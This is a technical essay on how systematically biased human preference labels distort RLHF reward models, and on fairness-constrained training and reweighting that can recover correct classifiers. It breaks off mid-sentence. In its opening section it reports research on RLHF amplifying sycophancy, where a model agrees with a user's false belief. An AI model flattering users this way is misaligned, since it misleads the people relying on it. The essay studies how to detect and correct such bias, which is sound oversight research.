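# Correcting systematically biased human feedback without knowing how it is biased

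## How biased feedback gets into a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of their output. Developers use it for goals that are easier to recognize than to write down. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is more helpful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow requests. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Third, they train the language model further so that its responses score well. The method became famous with ChatGPT. Developers now combine it with training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check,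 but according to Lambert, it is still the dominant method in the stage that deals with human preferences.

That stage depends on the quality of the judgments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference label is not ground truth in the way the answer to a mathematics problem is. People give these labels under instructions and time pressure, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Some of these errors are accidental, but others are systematic, and a reward model fitted to them will learn the same bias.

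### From comparisons to scores

The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses, and a label saying which response the annotator preferred. To get from pairs to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The assumption is that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

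The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, annotators split evenly. If A leads by 1, about 73% of them prefer A, and if it leads by 2, about 88% do.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

−log σ(s(preferred response) − s(rejected response)).

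Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on differences between scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Only the differences matter, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. If many annotators compare responses A and B and a share q of them prefer A, the best-fitting score difference, A minus B, is log(q / (1 − q)). A well-fitted reward model therefore reproduces the preference shares in its data, whatever produced them.

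The scores then steer the language model. In the standard setup, training maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities for their responses, and the multiplier on the penalty is the KL weight. The ideal solution has a simple form. Training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by

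exp((s(A) − s(B)) / KL weight).

With a small KL weight, a small lead in score becomes a large lead in behavior. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a case. They suppose that annotators make a fifth of the labels under stressful conditions that raise the chance of preferring one kind of response by 15 percentage points. Across all labels, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives that kind of response a lead of about 0.12. At a KL weight of 0.1, the odds of producing it rise by a factor of 3.3. (The inputs are illustrative. Whether stress shifts preference labels at all is a hypothesis that the authors propose to test.)

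*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Training makes a behavior more common on a given prompt exactly when, among the starting model's own responses, the behavior is positively correlated with exp(score / KL weight). The size of the shift also depends on how evenly the starting model's responses are split between agreeing and not agreeing. If it almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little to amplify. The bias therefore comes from the reward model, which learned it from the labels, rather than from the optimization step.

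### Random noise and systematic bias

Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One response corrects the mistake and the other goes along with it. Out of 100 careful comparisons, 80 favor the correction. Now suppose 40 of the 100 labels are wrong. In the noisy version, errors are equally likely whichever response won, so they flip 32 of the 80 labels that favored the correction and 8 of the 20 that favored agreement. In the biased version, annotators picked the friendlier response in 40 comparisons where they should have preferred the correction.

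| Labels | For the correction | For agreement | Fitted lead of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 80 | 20 | +1.39 |
| 40 random flips | 56 | 44 | +0.24 |
| 40 flips toward agreement | 40 | 60 | −0.41 |

Both kinds of flips produce the same number of wrong labels, but the random flips only reduced the correction's lead, while the one-sided flips put agreement ahead. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and the KL weight is 0.5, training on the clean labels produces a model that gives 16 corrections for every agreement. With random flips, the model gives 1.6 corrections for every agreement, and with one-sided flips it gives 2.25 agreements for every correction.

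Collecting 10,000 labels instead of 100 makes the estimates of all three proportions more precise but doesn't change the proportions themselves. This helps when labels are noisy, but it doesn't correct bias. Noise still shrinks the preferred response's lead, however many labels are collected, but the order of the two responses stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Correlation between annotators is a separate problem, which makes estimates less precise without changing their average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

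Random flips affect real reward models much as the toy example suggests. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped a growing share of labels at random in a public preference dataset and trained two reward models on the result. For the model with 86 million parameters, the average lead of preferred over rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were swapped. For the model with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. (In the Sydney example it halves at 22%.) The share of pairs ranked correctly was less sensitive at first, falling by less than one percentage point with 10% of labels swapped. The effect also depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins nearly eliminated the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the widest margins left it largely intact.

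Consistent annotator errors can reverse an ordering only if they depend on something about the responses themselves. If annotators favor whichever response appears on the left, and the software places responses at random, the error affects corrections and agreements equally often. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under a stated condition, flips that depend only on position in the pair are equivalent to symmetric noise.

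### What a bias can attach to

Raters' bias may depend on the response type, a visible category such as refusals, answers, long replies or short replies. For example, raters who equate length with effort will favor long replies on every topic.

Errors can also depend on the prompt. An item group is defined by something the reward model receives as input, such as the prompt's language or topic. If the raters who judge answers in Swahili read it poorly, their mistakes will affect Swahili prompts but not English ones.

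Biases can also depend on who gave the label, for instance on the annotator's age group. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that about half the raters in one early OpenAI project were between 25 and 34. A standard reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input, so it has no access to the annotator's group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the datasets available for study do not reliably include rater identities. A correction that needs to know the annotator's group needs data that may not exist.

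The theory of correcting such biases began with a simpler task, classifying people. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider decisions such as whom to hire or lend to. A share r of the people belong to a disadvantaged group, B, and the rest to group A. The best possible classifier labels a share p of each group positive. It is wrong about a share η of people, because no one can tell for certain from an application form who will do well. The training data for group A are unbiased, but those for group B have one or both of two faults.

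Under-representation bias means examples from group B go missing at a rate that depends on their true label. A true positive from group B stays in the data with probability β₊, and a true negative with probability β₋. A company's hiring records would have this bias if strong candidates from group B tended to take other offers and never applied. Labeling bias means a true positive from group B is recorded as a negative with probability ν. This happens when a prejudiced manager marks qualified applicants from group B as unqualified.

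Either under-representation or labeling bias can ruin a classifier that only fits its data. Suppose the best classifier would accept 90 applicants from group B, and η is one third, so that 60 are true positives and 30 are not. Blum and Stangl illustrate under-representation with β₊ at one third and no negatives missing. Only 20 of the 60 positives then remain, negatives outnumber them, and the rule with the fewest errors on the data rejects all 90 applicants. With labeling bias, if ν is one third, 20 of the 60 positives are mislabeled as negatives. That leaves 40 positives and 50 negatives, so the rule with the fewest errors again rejects everyone. Each mislabeled person removes a positive and adds a negative, so flipping just over a quarter of the positives has the same effect as losing just over half of them.

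### Training under a fairness constraint

Blum and Stangl study constrained training as a remedy. It considers only the classifiers that satisfy a stated condition and chooses the one with the fewest errors on the data. Ruling out classifiers normally lowers accuracy, but it can help when the data are skewed, because the classifier with the fewest errors on skewed data may be a bad one.

Blum and Stangl consider three constraints, all originally proposed as definitions of fairness. Equal opportunity requires the classifier to accept the same proportion of each group among examples labeled positive. Equalized odds also requires this among examples labeled negative. Demographic parity ignores the labels and requires equal acceptance rates overall.

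The table gives counts for 100 people from each group. In group A, 50 people have positive labels, compared with 20 in group B. Group A is always treated the same way, and the other rows show three possible ways to treat group B.

| | Accepted, of those labeled positive | Accepted, of those labeled negative | Accepted overall | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50 of 100 | (comparison) |
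| Group B, cautious rule | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 100 | Equal opportunity |
| Group B, matched rule | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32 of 100 | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| Group B, quota rule | 20 of 20 (100%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 50 of 100 | Demographic parity |

Rejecting everyone in group B, the rule that looked best on the biased data above, would violate all three constraints. A developer has to check these constraints against the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, because no others are available. Blum and Stangl prove that, under certain assumptions, constrained training on the biased data still yields the classifier that is best on the true data, an outcome called recovery.

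### Four things one might not know

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, aims for something like recovery under the heading "systematic human error". The research agenda in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes an AI system that produces outputs whose quality is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it right away. Human raters, who know less about the task than the system does, express preferences about the outputs. The raters have limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and developers train the system on these preferences. The problem is how to get the system to produce good outputs anyway.

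Much depends on the assumption that true quality can be known. If two raters disagree because they want different things, there may be no correct label to recover, and calling either of them biased assumes that there is one. Most of the agenda's suggestions concern how to collect and combine judgments: weighting them by confidence, pooling them, letting raters confer, and giving raters AI assistants. A constraint on training instead works on labels that already exist.

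Whether such a tool can work depends on what is unknown about the bias: its size, its direction, whom it affects, or whether it exists.

The mildest case is not knowing how large the bias is. A bank may know that its loan officers marked down creditworthy applicants from one neighborhood, but not how often. Blum and Stangl's method addresses this case, since it doesn't require values for β₊, β₋ or ν. It does require knowing which group is affected, and it assumes that labels flip only from positive to negative.

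The direction of the bias is harder to do without. The manager of the Swahili raters may be sure that their judgments are biased but not know whether poor reading makes them too lenient or too harsh.

It may also be unclear whom or what the bias affects. UK AISI has looked at this case for debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and asks for a version that blocks systematic human errors "even if we don't know where they are". One proposal, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fixed fraction of questions, without specifying which ones. Somebody still has to supply that fraction. A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could check it without true answers to compare with. One reply was that, for some questions, more experts and more time will produce a better answer.

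Finally, nobody may know that the feedback is biased. Annotators are unlikely to report a bias. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. The usual accuracy check won't reveal the bias either if the test labels come from the same annotators, because a reward model that has learned their bias will agree with those labels more. Statistical tests detected the random swaps in Wu's training data, even at a swap rate of 10%, but they required either training several models or having a reference known to be clean. Wu says developers ordinarily have neither multiple models nor such a reference.

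## When a fairness constraint recovers the right classifier

Blum and Stangl's recovery result depends on strong assumptions about how the two groups resemble each other, and on two inequalities that compare the bias in group B's data with the clean data from group A.

### The assumptions

Each of the two groups has a best classifier, the rule that makes the fewest errors on the true data using the available features. The problem is only interesting if the two rules differ, because otherwise a developer could learn the rule from group A's clean data and ignore group B's.

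The two rules accept the same share p of their groups and have the same error rate η, which is below one half. Anyone a rule accepts has a chance η of being a true negative, however strong the application looks, and anyone it rejects has the same chance of being a true positive. The two groups therefore contain equal shares of true positives, p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η. Blum and Stangl concede that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to others where it seems to hold, such as certain crimes that groups commit at similar rates and are arrested for at very different rates.

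When group B's data have both faults, records go missing first (β₊ and β₋), and some of the remaining true positives are then mislabeled (ν). The proof depends on the bias being independent of the features, which means that among true positives, a strong application is as likely to go missing or be mislabeled as a weak one.

Suppose a bank has had 4,000 applicants, 3,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, so r = 0.25. A positive is a creditworthy applicant. The best classifier approves half of each group (p = 0.5), here called the upper half, and rejects the lower half. It is wrong about a fifth of applicants (η = 0.2). Half of group B's creditworthy applicants went to another bank and left no record (β₊ = 0.5), while everyone else's record survives (β₋ = 1). Loan officers then marked 40% of the remaining creditworthy applicants from group B as bad risks (ν = 0.4).

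| | True positives | True negatives | Positive labels in the records | Negative labels in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, upper half | 1,200 | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Group A, lower half | 300 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Group B, upper half | 400 | 100 | 120 | 180 |
| Group B, lower half | 100 | 400 | 30 | 420 |

The third row shows that, for each person originally in group B's upper half, the records contain a weight of 0.24 in positive labels and 0.36 in negative ones. Because the negative labels outweigh the positive ones, training without a constraint makes fewer errors on the records by rejecting everyone in group B. Doing this while using the best classifier for group A produces 750 errors on the records, compared with 810 when the best classifier is used for both groups. Measured against the true labels, however, it produces 1,100 errors instead of 800.

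(With η at zero, missing records alone could not cause this. The upper half of group B would contain only positives, and a few positives with no negatives among them still point the right way.)

### The theorem

Under equal opportunity, the bank can't reject all of group B and leave group A alone. Rejecting everyone in group B means accepting 0% of its labeled positives, so the bank would have to accept 0% of group A's as well, and group A's records make that expensive. Blum and Stangl prove that constrained training recovers the best classifier if two inequalities hold. One ensures that the best classifier makes fewer errors on the biased data than rejecting everybody:

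(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0.

The other ensures that it makes fewer errors than accepting everybody:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The inequality about rejecting everybody requires the upper halves of both groups, pooled together, to have more positive labels than negative ones. The term (1 − 2η) is group A's surplus of positives per person, and the square bracket is group B's surplus, which can be negative. The inequality about accepting everybody requires the pooled lower halves to have more negative labels than positive ones. The share p drops out of both inequalities.

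For the bank, the left-hand sides are 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42 and 0.45 + 0.195 = 0.645. Both are well above zero, so the constraint recovers the right classifier. In head counts, the pooled upper halves contain 1,320 positive labels and 480 negative, and the pooled lower halves contain 330 positive and 1,620 negative. Group B's upper half still has more negative labels than positive, but the positive majority in group A's upper half is large enough to outweigh this.

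Judged against the records, the constrained classifier appears to make 60 more errors than the unconstrained one. A developer who compared the two on held-out records of the same kind would pick the wrong one.

### Why only two rivals matter

The proof first has to show that the constraint permits the best classifier at all, since the developer can check equal opportunity only against the biased labels. In group A, the best classifier accepts 1,200 of the 1,500 people with positive labels, or 80%. In group B, it accepts 120 of 150, which is also 80%. This is no coincidence. Group B began with 400 true positives in its upper half and 100 in its lower half, and the bias cut both numbers to 30% of what they were (0.5 × 0.6), which left their ratio alone. In general, the best classifier's acceptance rate among group B's labeled positives is

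p(1 − η)β₊(1 − ν) / [p(1 − η)β₊(1 − ν) + (1 − p)ηβ₊(1 − ν)].

The factor β₊(1 − ν) cancels, leaving group A's rate, so nobody needs to know β₊ or ν. The rate β₋ does not appear because true negatives are never labeled positive.

Next, the proof has to deal with every other rule that satisfies the constraint. Within a group, a rule can depart from the best classifier by rejecting people in the upper half, by accepting people in the lower half, or by doing both. Blum and Stangl show that a rule that does both always makes more errors than it needs to. Take a rule that accepts 100 people from group B's lower half and rejects 25 from its upper half, counting heads before any records go missing. The 100 include 20 true positives and 80 true negatives. The 25 include 20 true positives and 5 true negatives. Now reverse both departures. The rule gives up 20 true positives and gains 20, so it still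 satisfies the constraint. The bias thins and flips both sets of 20 at the same rates, so they cancel out of the error count too. The only lasting change is that the rule accepts 75 fewer true negatives, which removes 75β₋ errors from the biased data. For a general η, reversing Δ wrong acceptances along with Δη/(1 − η) wrong rejections changes the errors by

Δβ₋[η²/(1 − η) − (1 − η)],

which is negative whenever η is below one half. The trade can continue until one kind of departure runs out, and it works in group A as well. (The trimmed rule may be one that the developer's software could never produce. That doesn't matter, because if the best classifier beats all the imaginable rules, it beats the available ones.)

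That leaves rules that only reject too many people or only accept too many. Equal opportunity requires such a rule to make errors at the same rate in both groups. For example, a rule that rejects a tenth of group A's upper half and accepts nobody from the lower half must do the same in group B, or the acceptance rates among labeled positives would differ.

The number of errors therefore changes linearly as the classifier moves from the best one toward either extreme. For the bank, rejecting a tenth of both upper halves makes 84 more errors on the records than the best classifier does, rejecting half of them makes 420 more, and rejecting everybody makes 840 more, for a total of 1,650. Because a straight line is lowest at one of its ends, either the best classifier or one of the two extremes has the fewest errors, and the inequalities rule out the extremes.

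### When group B is too large

In another example, a bank has 5,000 applicants, 3,000 of them in group B (r = 0.6). The features are less informative (η = 0.3), and only a fifth of group B's true positives leave a record (β₊ = 0.2). The other values are as before: p = 0.5, β₋ = 1 and ν = 0.4. In group A's upper half, positive labels outnumber negative ones 700 to 300. In group B's upper half, negative labels outnumber positive ones 534 to 126. Group A's surplus of 400 positive labels is slightly smaller than group B's deficit of 408, so the expression in the inequality about rejecting everybody is about −0.003.

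Constrained training then rejects all 5,000 people, because that makes 1,180 errors on the records, while the best classifier makes 1,188. Tying a badly recorded group to a well-recorded one can therefore lead to worse decisions for the well-recorded group too. Without the constraint, the bank would wrongly reject all of group B but treat group A correctly, making 2,100 true errors instead of the 2,500 it makes with the constraint.

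Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove the theorem in another way that makes it easier to see why size matters. They treat the constraint as a bonus for accepting a labeled positive in group B and a penalty for accepting one in group A. The constraint applies to acceptance rates, so the ratio of penalty to bonus depends on how many labeled positives each group has. The first bank has 1,500 in group A and 150 in group B, so a bonus of 1 in group B comes with a penalty of 0.1 in group A. For the classifier to accept group B's upper half, each of the 120 labeled positives there has to outweigh 1.5 negatives, which requires a bonus above 0.5. The classifier doesn't reject group A's upper half until the bonus reaches 7.5. Any bonus in between gives the right answer in both groups.

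At the second bank, group A has 1,000 labeled positives and group B has 180, so a bonus of 1 for group B comes with a penalty of 0.18 for group A. Group B needs a bonus of at least 3.24, but group A's classifier stops being correct at 3.17, so no bonus recovers the right classifier for both groups. Sharma and Deshpande show that, in general, the two inequalities are necessary for recovery as well as sufficient.

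### How much bias the constraint can absorb

A developer who doesn't know β₊, β₋ and ν can't calculate the inequalities. It is possible to prepare for the worst, however. The inequality about rejecting everybody is hardest to satisfy when no records are missing and nearly every true positive in group B has the wrong label. In that limit it becomes

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) > r,

and whenever this holds, the other inequality holds too. Blum and Stangl give two cases. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population, the constraint recovers the best classifier for every η below one third, whatever the rates of missing and wrong labels. If group B makes up as much as a third, η has to be below one quarter. The same formula gives a limit of 37.5% at η = 0.2, so the first bank, at 25%, would be safe under any amount of bias the model allows. As η approaches zero the limit approaches one half. If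 group B is the majority, some degree of bias always defeats the constraint.

Missing positives do less damage than wrong labels. When they are the only problem, the constraint works for any group B smaller than half the population if η is below 1/3. If group B is a quarter of the population, the constraint works for η up to 3/7.

The formula needs η, which group A's clean data provide, and the share r, which is harder to estimate because it refers to the population before any records disappeared. At the first bank, group B makes up 25% of applicants but only 20% of the records (750 of 3,750), and a developer who used 20% would overestimate the margin of safety.

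### Other remedies for the same data

Blum and Stangl compare equal opportunity with the two other constraints and with reweighting. Reweighting increases the weight of each example labeled positive in group B until positives make up the same share of the total weight in both groups, and then trains without a constraint.

| Method | Records missing | Labels wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers if the inequalities hold | Recovers if the inequalities hold | Recovers if the inequalities hold |
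| Equalized odds | Recovers if the inequalities hold | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic parity, checked on the surviving records | Fails | Recovers if the inequalities hold (Blum and Stangl say it fails) | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Sometimes fails |

Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong because it also requires the classifier to accept labeled negatives at the same rate in both groups. Mislabeled positives are mostly in group B's upper half, where the best classifier accepts them, so it appears to accept too many negatives. At the first bank, it accepts 20% of labeled negatives in group A and 30% in group B, which violates equalized odds. When records are missing but the labels are correct, β₋ cancels out of this rate, just as β₊ cancels out of the rate for labeled positives, and the best classifier satisfies the constraint.

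Missing records distort the overall acceptance rates that demographic parity compares. In Blum and Stangl's example, η = 0, p = 1/2 and half of group B's positives are missing. The best classifier accepts a third of group B's surviving records and half of group A's, so it violates demographic parity.

They are mistaken to also dismiss demographic parity for wrong labels. Demographic parity does not depend on labels, and a wrong label changes neither who is in the data nor their features, as Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to be fair?*. The best classifier therefore still accepts a share p of each group. Sharma and Deshpande derive the conditions under which it also makes the fewest errors of any classifier that satisfies demographic parity. If no records are missing, these conditions reduce to the same two inequalities as for equal opportunity. In *Social Bias Meets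 Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) reach a compatible result in a model where a lender sees one score per person and approves everyone above a cutoff. When some of the disadvantaged group's positives are mislabeled as negative, cutoffs chosen under demographic parity or equal opportunity still satisfy the same constraint on the true data, but cutoffs chosen to equalize false positives do not.

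Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for demographic parity also cover missing records, but they use acceptance rates over the original population. A bank could calculate those rates if it had kept every application and lacked only some of the outcomes.

Failing to recover the best classifier does not always have serious consequences. The next table shows each method's result at the first bank, where records are missing and labels are wrong.

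| Method | Group A | Group B | True errors among 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Best rule | Rejects everyone | 1,100 |
| Equalized odds | Rejects 50 people from the upper half and accepts 200 from the lower half | Best rule | 950 |
| Demographic parity, checked on the surviving records | Best rule | Accepts the upper half and a sixth of the lower half | 850 |
| Equal opportunity | Best rule | Best rule | 800 |
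| Reweighting | Best rule | Best rule | 800 |

Every correction is better than none in this case. Equalized odds classifies group B correctly but makes less accurate decisions for group A in order to match group B's inflated false positive rate, even though group A's data were never in doubt.

Reweighting does as well as equal opportunity at the first bank and better at the second. At the second bank, group B's records contain 180 positive labels and 1,620 negative ones, while group A's are evenly split, so each positive label in group B gets a weight of 9. With these weights, positive labels outweigh negative ones by 1,134 to 534 in the upper half, which is correctly accepted, and negative labels outweigh positive ones by 1,086 to 486 in the lower half, which is correctly rejected. Group B's size does not prevent this, because giving group B extra weight does not harm group A.

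Reweighting can fail when two biases offset each other in a group's share of positive labels. Blum and Stangl's counterexample has η = 0, p = 1/4, ν = 1/2, β₊ = 1 and β₋ = 1/3. Of 1,200 people in group B, 300 are true positives and 900 are true negatives. Two thirds of the negatives are missing from the data, leaving 300, and half of the positives are labeled negative. The records therefore show 150 positives among 600 people, the same one-quarter share as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. Yet the upper part of group B, which should be entirely positive, has 150 positive labels and 150 negative ones, so accepting these people and rejecting them give the same training error. If ν rises to 0.6, the weight on positive labels becomes 4/3, but the negatives in the upper part still outweigh the positives by 180 to 160, and reweighting rejects the whole group. Equal opportunity recovers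 the best classifier at ν = 1/2 for any size of group B, and at ν = 0.6 as long as group B is below about 83% of the population.

So neither method is always better. Reweighting relies on the overall share of positives, which two biases can together leave unchanged, while equal opportunity needs group A to be large enough for its data to outweigh group B's.

Blum and Stangl also warn about a fourth constraint, calibration, which many people regard as the least controversial fairness requirement. For a yes-or-no classifier, calibration requires the share of positives among accepted people to be the same in each group, and the share among rejected people to be the same as well. When positives are missing from group B, the best classifier violates this requirement on the biased data, so calibrated training always returns a worse classifier, even if the bias is mild enough for ordinary training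 to succeed. If the bias is severe, the only way to satisfy calibration is to accept everyone in one group and reject everyone in the other.

### What the developer has to know

The developer doesn't need to know β₊, β₋ or ν, but does need to know each person's group, at least in the training data. The classifier also needs the group, or features that reveal it, when it makes decisions, because the best rules for the two groups differ.

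The calculation treats the groups symmetrically, so a developer could run it without knowing whether the loan officers were unfair to group A or group B. But the guarantee holds only if the affected group is small enough and the other group's data is clean. To reweight the data, a developer must know from the start which group was treated unfairly, because someone has to decide which group's share of positives is correct.

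When the bias produces wrong labels, the developer must also know which label it suppresses. Suppose the first bank's officers had instead kept every record but marked 40% of group B's bad risks as creditworthy. Group B would have 700 positive labels, and the best classifier would accept 440 of those people, or 63%, compared with 80% in group A. Equal opportunity requires these rates to match, so it would rule out the best classifier. The constraint that works here equalizes acceptance rates among labeled negatives instead. Those labels are still correct, and the best classifier accepts 20% of the people who have them in both groups. When the bias removes records, the direction doesn't matter, because the theorem holds whether positives, negatives or both are missing.

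The least visible requirement is that p and η really are equal across the groups. This assumption takes the place of knowledge about the rates. Group B's records alone can't distinguish a creditworthy group with biased records from a less creditworthy group with accurate ones. The constraint resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the best classifier accepts the same share of positives in both groups, which is a claim about the world that the biased data cannot confirm. (What happens when it is false is the subject of the next section.)

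### Limited data and limited computing

Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, and they offer no efficient way to find the best classifier that satisfies the constraint.

With limited data, exact equality is usually impossible. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one group has two labeled positives and the other has three. The possible acceptance rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second, so they match only if the classifier accepts all of the labeled positives or none. Developers therefore have to tolerate a small gap between the rates, which can bring back some of the bias. At the first bank, rejecting people in group B's upper half fits the records better, so the trained classifier will reject as many of them as the tolerance allows. A tolerance of 5 percentage points allows it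 to reject one in sixteen of them.

A smaller tolerance needs more data, and the amount depends on the rarest combination of group and label. Woodworth and colleagues calculate how many records are enough to tell a classifier with equal rates from one whose rates differ by a given amount. For a gap of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 83,000 records for the first bank's data before the bias, when positives from group B are 12.5% of the total. The bias reduces that share to 4%, which raises the figure to about 260,000. These numbers are large enough to guarantee the result, so fewer records will often be enough. Still, the need for more data makes it less impressive that the constraint can correct for almost any amount of mislabeling. If ν is 0.99, only one in a hundred true positives in group B keeps its label, and the whole correction for that group depends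 on those few.

Woodworth and colleagues prove that finding a good classifier under equalized odds can take exponential time in the worst case, even if the classifier only has to perform comparably to simple linear rules and satisfy the constraint approximately. The proof relies on a standard kind of assumption about which problems are computationally hard.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that developers can use in practice, based on the same kind of penalty as Sharma and Deshpande's proof. The algorithm starts with equal penalties and trains a classifier on weighted examples, which ordinary software can do. It then measures how far the classifier violates the constraint, raises the penalty for that violation, and trains again. After enough rounds, the average of all the classifiers comes close to the most accurate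 solution that satisfies the constraint. To decide a case, the system picks one of the classifiers at random and applies it. The method handles equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity, but not calibration, because calibration groups people by the classifier's own decisions. Its guarantee assumes that the software solves each weighted training problem exactly. That can itself be intractable, so the guarantee does not contradict the hardness result.

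## What happens when the theorem's assumptions are relaxed

The recovery theorem assumes that the best classifier has the same chance of error on every person, that it accepts the same share of both groups, and that the bias affects every true positive in group B with the same probability. Real data will violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Developers can drop the first one with little harm, but when some of the others fail, the constraint can do more damage than the bias.

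### Bias as a shift of thresholds

Sharma and Deshpande start from the chance that a person with given features is a true positive, written π here. In group B, bias replaces π with the chance that a surviving record with those features has a positive label:

recorded chance = (1 − ν)β₊π / [β₊π + β₋(1 − π)].

A formula like this, which divides one linear expression by another, is called a linear fractional map. At the first bank in the previous section (β₊ = 0.5, β₋ = 1, ν = 0.4), it turns the upper half's chance of 0.8 into 0.4 and the lower half's chance of 0.2 into 0.07. The upper half still has the higher chance, and Sharma and Deshpande show that Blum and Stangl's bias always preserves this order. The biased records therefore still rank applicants within group B correctly, but they can lead the bank to set the wrong cutoff.

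Ordinary training accepts anyone whose recorded chance is above one half. For group B at this bank, that amounts to demanding a true chance above 0.91. Equal opportunity moves the thresholds of both groups at once, and a single number λ, which sets the bonus and penalty described in the previous section, determines how far:

threshold for group B = 1 / [1 + (1 − 2ν)β₊/β₋ + λ/(β₋b)]

threshold for group A = 1 / (2 − λ/a)

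Here a and b are the shares of the original population who are true positives from group A and group B. At the first bank, a is 0.375 and b is 0.125. Setting λ to 0.1 lowers group B's threshold from 0.91 to 0.53 and raises group A's from 0.50 to 0.58. Nobody at this bank has a true chance between 0.2 and 0.8, so any two thresholds in that gap produce the best classifier. The theorem's two inequalities hold exactly when some λ puts both thresholds in the gap, so they are necessary as well as sufficient.

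### Uneven errors and borderline cases

This argument depends on the gap, but Sharma and Deshpande let the chance of being misclassified vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds a ceiling below one half. Statisticians call this Massart noise. The two inequalities are still sufficient if η stands for the ceiling, and they can hold even when the labels are very noisy. For example, suppose the ceiling is 0.45, group B is a quarter of the population, 5% of its positives are mislabeled and no negatives are missing. The inequalities then hold as long as at least 31% of group B's positives stay in the data.

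The result needs one more assumption than the paper lists. Sharma and Deshpande assume that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and that both groups contain the same share of true positives, and they conclude that the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity. This doesn't follow if the classifier's error rate differs between the groups. Suppose the best classifier accepts half of each group and misclassifies 10% of group A and 30% of group B, with each group's errors split evenly between acceptances and rejections. Half of each group is truly positive, yet the classifier accepts 90% of the positives in group A and only 70% in group B. The equal opportunity constraint would therefore exclude the best classifier even if the data were clean. The conclusion does follow if the groups are also required to have the same average error rate.

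Most real populations have no gap, because they include people whose chance of being a true positive is close to one half. For these populations, Sharma and Deshpande use a classifier that may abstain. Each abstention adds η to its loss and each error adds 1, so the best such classifier accepts people whose chance is at least 1 − η, rejects those whose chance is at most η, and abstains on the rest. The paper's theorem assumes that this classifier accepts the same share of true positives in each group. If the usual two inequalities also hold, ordinary constrained training on the biased data is supposed to produce a classifier that matches the abstaining one wherever the latter makes a decision, so any mistakes would be confined to borderline people.

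This claim is too strong as stated. It fails, for example, on unbiased data with 1,900 people in group A and 100 in group B. In group A, half have a 90% chance of being positive, a tenth have a 60% chance, and the rest have a 10% chance. In group B, half have a 90% chance and half have a 20% chance. A classifier that abstains when the chance is between 25% and 75% accepts 82% of the true positives in each group, as the theorem requires. The best ordinary classifier also accepts group A's borderline people, which raises group A's rate to 93%. Constrained training has to equalize the two groups' rates, and it adds the fewest errors by accepting 30 of the people in group B with a 20% chance. That adds 18 errors, while rejecting group A's borderline people would add 38. The constrained classifier therefore accepts people whom the abstaining classifier confidently rejects. The proof does work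 if borderline people also account for the same share of true positives in each group.

### When the choice of classifiers is limited

So far the developer could choose any rule at all. In practice, the choice may be limited to linear rules, say, and the best available rule may not be a threshold on π. Sharma and Deshpande's most general theorem covers any set of classifiers, provided that the best one in the set satisfies equal opportunity and is robust. Robust means that it remains the best in the set when the chances in each group pass through any order-preserving linear fractional map that is within ε of changing nothing. The theorem then requires

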